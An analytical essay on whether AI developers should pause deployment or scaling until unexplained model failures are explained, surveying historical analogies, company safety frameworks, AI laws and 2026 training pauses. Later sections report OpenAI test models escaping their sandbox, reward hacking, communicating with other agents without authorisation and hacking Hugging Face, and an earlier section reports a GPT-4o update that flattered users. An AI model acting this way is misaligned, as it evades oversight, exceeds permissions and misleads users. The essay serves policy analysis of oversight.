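One of their own examples turned out to have a mundane explanation. Training had broken down after a change in how the software rounded numbers, which seemed to show how fragile the methods were. After the talk, a colleague found that the rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. Some unexplained failures are easy to explain once somebody investigates, and a gate would at least require an investigation.

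LeCun is broadly right about the order of events, but his examples differ a lot in how much users were harmed before the theory arrived. A telescope built without a theory of optics might give a blurred image, and a radio operator without information theory might receive a garbled message. Steam engine boilers exploded and killed thousands of people. Early flying was deadly too, although at first it mostly killed people who had chosen the risk, such as the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal in 1896.

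LeCun compared Rahimi's complaint to criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot, a founder of thermodynamics. But Watt is an awkward example because, although he was happy to use steam engines before theory could explain them, he was unwilling to scale them up and opposed the high-pressure engines that later exploded.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine rightly relies on treatments it can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Persuasive explanations, on the other hand, have hurt patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer because they believed this would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

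London concluded that where people know little about causes, careful testing should take priority over explanation. He would limit a medical AI system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases. He would also compare it with existing care in trials and keep checking it afterward.

This is a strong argument for using an unexplained AI system on a narrow, well-tested task, but a weaker one for a general chatbot, which people use for almost anything. It doesn't help much with scaling either, since a larger model is more like a new drug than a larger dose of the old one. London was also mostly defending treatments whose benefits nobody can explain, while a gate concerns unexplained harm, so thalidomide is a better test.

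A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. By the time most countries withdrew it in 1961 and 1962, about 10,000 children had been born with birth defects it had caused, according to Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues (2011), in *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. A single tablet could cause them. The United States largely escaped because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had held back approval in 1960 over a different problem, nerve damage in people taking the drug. Woodcock (1998) recounts in *Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785* that doctors in other countries discovered the birth defects while the agency waited for answers. The delay over one poorly understood failure protected Americans from another that nobody at the agency knew about, a kind of lucky benefit that calculations of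 the value of waiting usually leave out.

Thalidomide then proved useful for treating a painful complication of leprosy. In the 1960s, a doctor gave it as a sedative to a patient with the condition, and the patient's skin lesions cleared up within three days. In a later trial coordinated by the World Health Organization, the lesions disappeared within about a week in 75% of treatment courses with thalidomide, compared with roughly 25% with a low dose of aspirin.

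The FDA approved the drug for this condition on July 16, 1998, although nobody knew how it damaged a fetus. Doctors did know when the damage occurred, and the restrictions relied on that. According to the FDA (1998), only registered doctors could prescribe the drug, and no prescription could exceed a month's supply. A woman needed a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours of starting treatment, had to keep taking tests, and had to use two forms of contraception. Men had to use condoms with women who could become pregnant, because nobody knew whether semen contained the drug.

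Researchers in Japan did not identify thalidomide's target, a protein called cereblon, until 2010. They confirmed its role by giving zebrafish and chick embryos a version of the protein that thalidomide can't attach to, which reversed the defects. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020) still describes the later steps as unclear. A rule requiring an explanation before approval would have kept the drug off the US market for at least another 12 years.

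Brazil's experience shows how much the approval depended on the restrictions. Brazil has used thalidomide for leprosy since 1965, with weaker controls. Between 1969 and 1995, doctors reported 34 cases of thalidomide birth defects in South America, 33 of them in Brazil, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. In two of three more cases from 2005 and 2006, the mother had taken pills prescribed to someone else. Some women mistook the drug for a contraceptive because the package had a crossed-out picture of a pregnant woman.

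The thalidomide case therefore supports using a product with a grave unexplained failure when people know what triggers the failure and can keep users from triggering it. A pregnancy test identifies the patients at risk fairly well, but no comparable test identifies the questions to which a model will invent an answer. A warning under the chat box is also about as easy to misread or ignore as the warning picture on a thalidomide package.

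### Intellectual debt

Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain accepts that it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knows how it works. But in *Intellectual Debt* (2022), he compares using an answer without its explanation to taking out a loan. The benefit comes at once, but the explanation may come much later, as with aspirin, or never.

His main worry is the total debt, because a trial tests one system alone, but systems also affect one another. He gives the example of two Amazon booksellers whose software set prices automatically. One always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other always charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and a used book about flies reached $1.7 million. Each rule was simple and made sense by itself. Thousands of AI systems that nobody can explain could interact in much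 stranger ways.

Unexplained systems can also fail on unusual inputs, and people can't predict these failures from a long record of correct answers. Students at MIT changed a photo of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole.

Zittrain proposes a balance sheet, a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, with access for academics to the hidden data and algorithms behind the important ones. This is much milder than blocking deployment until failures are explained. The record would resemble the list of unresolved safety issues that US nuclear regulators kept, and it would have the same weakness if nobody had to find the missing explanations. But it would be cheap, and it would show when many hospitals or banks depended on the same unexplained model.

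### Whether interpretability can deliver

A developer that waits for an explanation needs some reason to expect one. Amodei made the optimistic case in April 2025. He hoped interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would lead to something like an MRI scan for AI that could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power before a model was deployed. In an earlier trial at Anthropic, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools.

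By Amodei's own estimates, very powerful AI might arrive before researchers could reliably scan models for problems. He bet that a reliable scan would arrive within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, though Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them in total ignorance of how they work. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so researchers would have found at most about 3% of them. He didn't want governments to require such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do.

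Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability is worth pursuing but is unlikely to detect deception with high reliability. The tools miss things and introduce errors, and a search that finds no deception doesn't prove there is none. He didn't expect testing a model from the outside to be highly reliable either, and preferred to combine several imperfect methods.

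Nanda's objection is strongest against a gate that requires proof that a model is safe in general. Explaining a failure that has already occurred is easier, because investigators have a behavior to trace and can test a proposed cause by experiment. Work of this kind produced the partial account of confabulation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It would be reasonable to expect interpretability to explain some known failures in the next few years, but not to show that a model has no others.

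### When the explanation needs the larger model

Some failures may be impossible to explain until developers take the step that a block would prevent, such as training a larger model. GPT-4o-mini barely showed the emergent misalignment that appeared in GPT-4o, so researchers with only the smaller model would have had little to study. More capable models may also be better at helping with this research. Anthropic already uses AI to label the millions of features it finds in its models, which are too many for people to label by hand.

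This is sometimes a good reason to train a larger model, but not to sell it. Engineers needed a whole Comet in a water tank to find out why its cabin burst, but they didn't need to fly passengers. A developer can similarly train a model for study and restrict what it does. Anthropic has announced a small step like this, a 14-day period in which it won't use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, though safety research can go ahead.

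The objection also holds only if the developer has nothing left to learn from its current model. A developer that hasn't yet tried to reproduce the failure, vary the conditions or search the training data can't plausibly say that only a larger model will help. The same argument could also be used to justify scaling again, because the next model will have failures that an even larger one might explain.

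### Rivals that will not wait

A developer that stops by itself may only hand the lead to a less careful company. Anthropic has made this point, saying that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation. Downes (2026) quotes the statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down.

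Companies face real pressure not to wait, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also puts their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Waiting several weeks would use up part of that lead. NASA needed two years to explain the problem with Orion's heat shield, and a delay that long would eliminate the lead entirely.

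How much a rival's behavior matters depends on the failure. If a model adds false details to patients' records, holding it back protects a hospital's patients unless the hospital buys an equally bad system from another developer. Rivals' behavior matters far more when the harm would spread to everyone whichever company caused it. Even then, the expectation that rivals will release a dangerous model can be self-fulfilling, because if each of four companies releases one on the expectation that the other three will, all four will have been right.

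Companies also copy each other's caution to some extent. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the hiring effect but thinks that Anthropic's standards are still far too low and that its example therefore draws others into a dangerous race with little gain in safety. The competition objection is therefore a better argument for a rule that binds everyone than for no rule.

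### A demand that nobody can meet

An explanation might never come, or might take decades. The 787 investigators never learned how the battery's short circuits began. Kazei's work on small models suggests that confabulation may not come from a faulty part. Researchers took about half a century to explain how thalidomide causes birth defects. Requiring an explanation before deployment or scaling could therefore become a permanent ban that nobody openly decided on.

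The argument for a gate avoids the worst effects of waiting by accepting containment as an alternative to understanding, which is how the 787 and thalidomide both returned to use. A developer could also set a date for reviewing the gate. But the review has to be a real decision, because if the gate opens automatically on that date, a company can do nothing until then. Developers also shouldn't treat a failure as less dangerous because they can't explain it. If an investigation hasn't explained the failure and containment isn't possible, the developer knows as little about the worst outcome as it did at the start.

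### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei now wants the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic has delayed its next training run. But he still considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

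In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which gives him a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, or roughly 27,000 a day. If AI is going to cure it, each day that a pause delays the cure means many more deaths.

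A short pause may postpone very little, though. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a forecasting model in which delaying pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. If useful capabilities are delayed by about as much, pausing sacrifices little. A waiting period before companies use each new model for AI research would cause a longer delay. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, but a developer investigating a particular failure cares more about what it can learn during the wait.

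Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks nobody should build AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to do it safely, which he expects to take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 isn't enough and that the driver has to stop.

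The disagreement is largely about whether warnings will come in time. There was plenty of warning with the welded ships, but not with the Comet. Moving slowly helps only if developers can see a danger before they reach it. Amodei believes that careful testing and a look inside the model can reveal danger that early, and Häggström doesn't.

Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, rather than rely mainly on approving models that look safe enough. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block a particular model, but he thinks these decisions will inevitably rest on contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

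### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has an AI agent with an unexplained failure and can either release it now or investigate for three months first. All the numbers are invented. The agent would bring benefits of $20 million a month for two years, $480 million in all, and a three-month delay would lose $60 million of that. The failure has a 10% chance of being serious, in which case it would do $1 billion of harm. The investigation has a 50% chance of either removing the failure or showing it to be harmless. If it does neither, the developer releases the agent anyway.

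The expected harm from releasing now is 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. The investigation would avoid half of that:

0.5 × 0.1 × $1,000 million = $50 million

This is less than the $60 million cost of the delay, so the developer should release the agent, but only just. Changing any one of the inputs a little would reverse the decision:

| Input | Invented value | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
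| Chance that the investigation succeeds | 50% | above 60% |
| Chance that the failure is serious | 10% | above 12% |
| Harm if it is serious | $1 billion | above $1.2 billion |
| Length of the delay | 3 months | below 2.5 months |

The harm avoided is the product of the chance of success, the delay, and the harm from the failure, so raising any of the three by a fifth has the same effect. Their relative importance depends on how wrong each estimate could be. The chance of success can't exceed 100%, so correcting it can at most double the result. The delay might be off by a factor of a few. But the harm from a failure that nobody understands could be $10 million or $100 billion, so that estimate usually decides the answer.

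Whoever supplies the estimate therefore has a lot of power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. A company that gains from a release has an obvious reason to choose a low estimate of the harm.

Whether the developer can undo the release also changes the result. Suppose the $1 billion of harm would build up evenly over ten months, and the developer could notice the problem and withdraw the agent after one month. The harm would then be $100 million, and the investigation would avoid only $5 million of expected harm. The developer should release the agent and watch it closely. If it had published the weights, it couldn't withdraw them, and the original figures would apply.

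Suppose the harm would be $100 billion and irreversible. Releasing the agent immediately would bring $480 million in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm. Releasing it after a failed investigation would be almost as bad, so the developer should release it only if the investigation succeeds. That policy is worth $210 million on average, half of the remaining $420 million. A low chance of success makes the investigation less valuable but doesn't justify releasing the agent, which stays unreleased after a failed investigation unless someone finds a way to contain the failure.

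Competition doesn't easily overturn this result. If a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, the developer's release adds no harm, but the developer would have to be more than 95% sure of that before the $480 million in benefits outweighed the harm its release might add. But for the $1 billion failure, the decision was already close, so even a modest chance that a rival would do the same damage makes waiting clearly worse.

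## What company rules and laws treat as grounds to stop

A developer deciding whether to wait because of an unexplained failure usually starts from existing rules. The leading companies have published rules about when they will hold a model back, and the European Union, California and New York have added their own. Most of these rules were written to address dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, and it isn't clear that they cover a model that fails for reasons nobody understands.

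### OpenAI's flattering update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, and by Sunday it was clear that the updated model was far too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

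OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how the company came to release the update. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the company had no pre-release test for that. OpenAI gave the test results and user data more weight than the testers' impressions, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

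The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training reward. OpenAI thinks this new reward helped weaken the one that had been keeping flattery in check. If people enjoy being flattered, their ratings will bias both the training and the trial, and flattery will improve the model's trial results.

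OpenAI also explained that the tests that could stop a launch at the time mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly." That helps explain how OpenAI could release o3 earlier the same month without knowing why it invented so many answers, even though OpenAI had measured the failure and published the result.

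OpenAI promised to start formally considering hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, even if it could measure them only roughly and even if user trials looked good. This is broader than a rule against launching with unexplained failures, because a tester's hunch about something nobody has named yet could be enough to stop a launch. It is also vaguer, because OpenAI didn't say how bad a failure had to be. Nor did it say that anyone had to find the cause before the launch could go ahead.

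Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise. The best evidence that it has, at least in part, is that alignment evaluations could have blocked Astra's use inside the company. The evidence on hallucination is much weaker. OpenAI publishes error rates, but neither of its published frameworks for release decisions includes a rate that would stop a launch. OpenAI may still have kept the promise, since the public might never hear about a launch it delayed because of hallucinations.

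### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any area, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development, so the framework can delay training as well as release. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

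One of these triggers has already applied to an OpenAI model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards. If Astra had instead invented facts twice as often as its predecessor, that alone would not have triggered any requirement in OpenAI's framework.

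Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 version also lets OpenAI consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one, whereas the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, welcomes the new attention to misalignment in internal use but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

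A rule based on capability also depends on a correct estimate of that capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which uses roughly 20% more computing power. In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer fit the systems it was building.

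OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28 to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It applies to severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has added enough protection.

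The four categories don't include confabulation. Loss of control is closer to a failure in our sense, but its levels also describe what a model can do. A model reaches the second level partly by being able to evade detection reliably, including by people or software reading its chain of thought. How often it has evaded detection, and why, would matter only as evidence about the overall risk.

Under one provision, not knowing what a model can do is a reason for more caution. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It could apply the same principle to a failure whose worst outcome it can't rule out, but its framework doesn't do so.

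After a safety incident, OpenAI's response team must determine the root cause, and the company then works on longer-term solutions. The company can contain the incident in the meantime. The procedure does not require the model to stay out of service until the team finds the cause.

In September 2026 OpenAI published two documents that deal more directly with misbehavior. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose it, and came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Unusually, the framework is triggered by what a model did, but it is voluntary and governs disclosure, not whether a model can be deployed or scaled.

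OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* addresses scaling. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover investigations of misalignment incidents as well as safeguards, so they are probably the most promising place for a rule about unexplained failures. For now OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework. However, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it put its largest planned run on hold to gather more evidence of alignment.

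### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic used to have a firmer rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose models could sabotage important work make a strong argument that the models won't do so. The recommendation applies to models with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act independently and covertly. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it can't guarantee that it will.

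The trigger here is again capability combined with access. But observed behavior matters more than in OpenAI's frameworks, because the developer's argument will probably have to include evidence that its models don't tend to deceive or sabotage. A developer that had caught its model sabotaging a test and couldn't explain why should find that argument hard to make. The policy doesn't require the developer to find the cause, though, so it could still make the argument by showing that its monitoring would catch any sabotage.

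Anthropic has promised to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both involving a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, and Anthropic must match those measures.

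The first commitment stops applying once a rival catches up, even if nobody has learned anything about the risk. Because the leading companies are so close together, it may rarely apply at all. OpenAI's exception for critical-risk models has the same problem. The problem follows from the competition objection, since neither company is willing to promise to stop while others continue. However, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it, and in November it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

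Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, discusses the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says one original goal was to create urgency. The hope was that a company would hurry to build certain protections if it had said it couldn't safely train a certain kind of model without them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But it concludes that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. I think that is right, but a promise with this many exceptions gives outsiders little to hold the company to.

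Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a risk report, published every three to six months, in which it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The August *Risk Report* (2026) treats known and unknown misalignment separately. For known misalignment, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It therefore relies on an estimate of the harm and on containment, much as Boeing did with the 787's battery. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which means the argument may not apply to the next model.

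### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) also treats a failure as important mainly for what it reveals about a dangerous ability. The company defines "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and tests its models for early signs that they are approaching one. A model that reaches a level needs a safety case review before its public launch and, if the level concerns AI research, before large-scale internal use too. The framework also covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down, but DeepMind describes that part as exploratory.

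### The European Union, the American states and NIST

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. On paper, this is the broadest condition because it covers all three decisions.

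The developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk and defines them mainly by capability. But the code also lists tendencies that can be a source of systemic risk, including hallucination. A developer therefore can't ignore hallucination entirely, although it would have to stop only if the invented facts contributed to a very large harm.

After a serious incident, such as a death, the developer must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Its reports must include a root-cause analysis covering the model's output, the inputs that led to it and any safeguards that failed. This requirement is more specific than the draft that Ezell and colleagues criticized, but a developer could still meet it by identifying only what triggered the failure.

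California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state doesn't decide when a model is too dangerous to release, so the law requires a developer to stop over unexplained failures only if the developer's own plan does.

Developers must also tell California about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception, which requires no harm, is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must describe the incident and explain why it qualifies, but doesn't have to give a cause.

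New York came closer to a law that would block deployment. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

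NIST's profile is the only one of these documents that treats confabulation as a main risk in its own right. It suggests setting minimum performance thresholds for go/no-go decisions and having a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. It also suggests ways to investigate a model's answers, such as changing part of a prompt to see whether the answer changes. All of this is voluntary, so a company can adopt the thresholds without investigating the answers.

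### Where causes enter

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | What it can block | Role of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch promise | Company promise | Observed behavior, including testers' impressions | Public release | None stated |
| Preparedness Framework | Company policy, rewrite announced | Capability | Release, and development at the Critical level | None stated |
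| Frontier Governance Framework | Company policy written to meet legal duties | Mainly capability | Deployment | OpenAI looks for it after an incident |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Company policy | Capability, access and competitors' position | Development and deployment, in two situations | None stated |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Company policy | Capability | Release and some internal use | None stated |
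| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Mainly capability; serious harm for reports | Development, release and use | Developer reports it after serious harm |
| SB 53 | In force | Incidents, for reports | Nothing beyond the company's own plan | None required |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Incidents, for reports | Nothing directly | None required |
| NIST profile | Voluntary | Any of twelve risks, including confabulation | Nothing | Suggested investigation |

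Most of these rules depend on what a model can do or what harm has occurred. Only OpenAI's promise and NIST's profile would clearly treat an ordinary behavioral failure as a possible reason to stop, and no court or regulator can enforce either. The rules that mention causes do so only in connection with incidents that have already happened, and none of the nine blocks deployment or scaling until someone has found the cause of a failure.

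There are good reasons to base these rules on dangerous capabilities. A developer can test for them before anyone gets hurt, and a model that can't break into computers won't do so however strangely it fails. Legislators can also write a rule about capability without first settling what counts as an explanation. But capability tests become less useful as models improve, because once every leading model can carry out a serious cyberattack, the tests no longer separate the safer models from the more dangerous ones. The risk then depends on whether a model will use that ability when nobody wants it to, and an unexplained failure could be the best evidence available.

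### An agency that could investigate

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research proposes a system that would give causes a larger role. A US developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, arguing that it doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident. For example, if the developer had claimed that the model couldn't help an amateur find and exploit a software flaw, and a tester saw it do so, that would be an incident even if nobody had attacked anything.

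Under Ortega's proposal, the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The agency could then demand access to the model and the relevant documents to investigate the cause, and require every relevant developer to make changes based on what it found. Ortega models this on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents, where US agencies already have similar powers. METR's proposal for independent investigations depends much more on companies' cooperation.

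His definition of an incident suits unexplained failures well because it depends on whether the developer's argument still holds. But the proposal covers only extreme threats from publicly released models, so it would miss most confabulation and much of what goes wrong inside companies. A developer could also write a case so vague that hardly any event would weaken it. Ortega notes that interpretability tools can't yet reliably explain a system's output, so the agency couldn't simply inspect the model to find the cause. He expects inside access mainly to speed up testing from the outside. The agency would therefore sometimes have to choose a remedy before it had an explanation, as the FAA did with the 787.

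## The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training or testing after their models misbehaved, mostly without a written rule that clearly required it. Their actions are a better guide than their policies to how much a developer wants to know about a failure before continuing.

The first case was small. OpenAI had let some of its staff use a model trained to work on one task for a long time, but paused access after the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company wrote new tests based on the failures, worked on the model's alignment and began monitoring whole tasks before restoring limited access. This is roughly how a gate on internal deployment should work, although tests based on past failures may not catch new ones.

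### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. One of its teams noticed some of the behavior in late May. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to the tests but advised that there was no need to halt them. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew the models had used and resumed the tests on July 7. Within about a day the models were back on the internet. Much as with the Comet, people had fixed what they could think of without finding out why the failure kept happening.

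Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it halted all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. A different concern arose on August 7. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

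On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while it trained smaller models to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough. Neither the safeguard checks nor the evidence of alignment required it to establish the cause of the July incident.

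The incident alone might not have stopped the training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company also pointed to Astra's hacking ability, and it had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at the Critical level.

### What OpenAI could explain

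OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four behaviors that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating with other agents without authorization, and adopting other agents' goals. OpenAI also blames itself for running the tests without many of the protections it gives to customers' models.

The evidence about persistence is the clearest. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some may have been impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason more also joined these discussions more often. OpenAI therefore knows a good deal about the conditions that trigger the failure.

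OpenAI is less sure where the behavior came from. Its training records showed that models had increasingly probed the computer systems around them during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this probing. OpenAI says this "may have contributed". It only "believes" that the unauthorized communication began because it had trained models to cooperate through an approved tool and the habit carried over to other settings. The more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply during training, while the overall rate stayed about the same. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but we might see the same trend if the model was simply becoming more capable.

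OpenAI could test the explanation by training two copies of a model, only one of them with the cooperation tool, and comparing how they behave when neither has the tool. Neither of its August reports describes such an experiment. METR reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it made experiments on it difficult and the failure harder to explain.

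In a new test, OpenAI changed the safeguards by running models with the instructions and software it uses for customers. The models were sometimes more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems. OpenAI could probably have made the incident much less likely this way without understanding its cause.

OpenAI is training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken, to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents, and to stay within their permissions on long tasks. These remedies depend on OpenAI's explanation being correct, but stronger isolation and monitoring should help even if it is wrong. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitors knowing what had happened, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of incident.

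One new OpenAI rule comes close to requiring a pause for unexplained failures. If a monitor raises its most serious alert, the staff on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work, even if they haven't confirmed a real problem. In June, by contrast, staff had let the tests continue after an alert.

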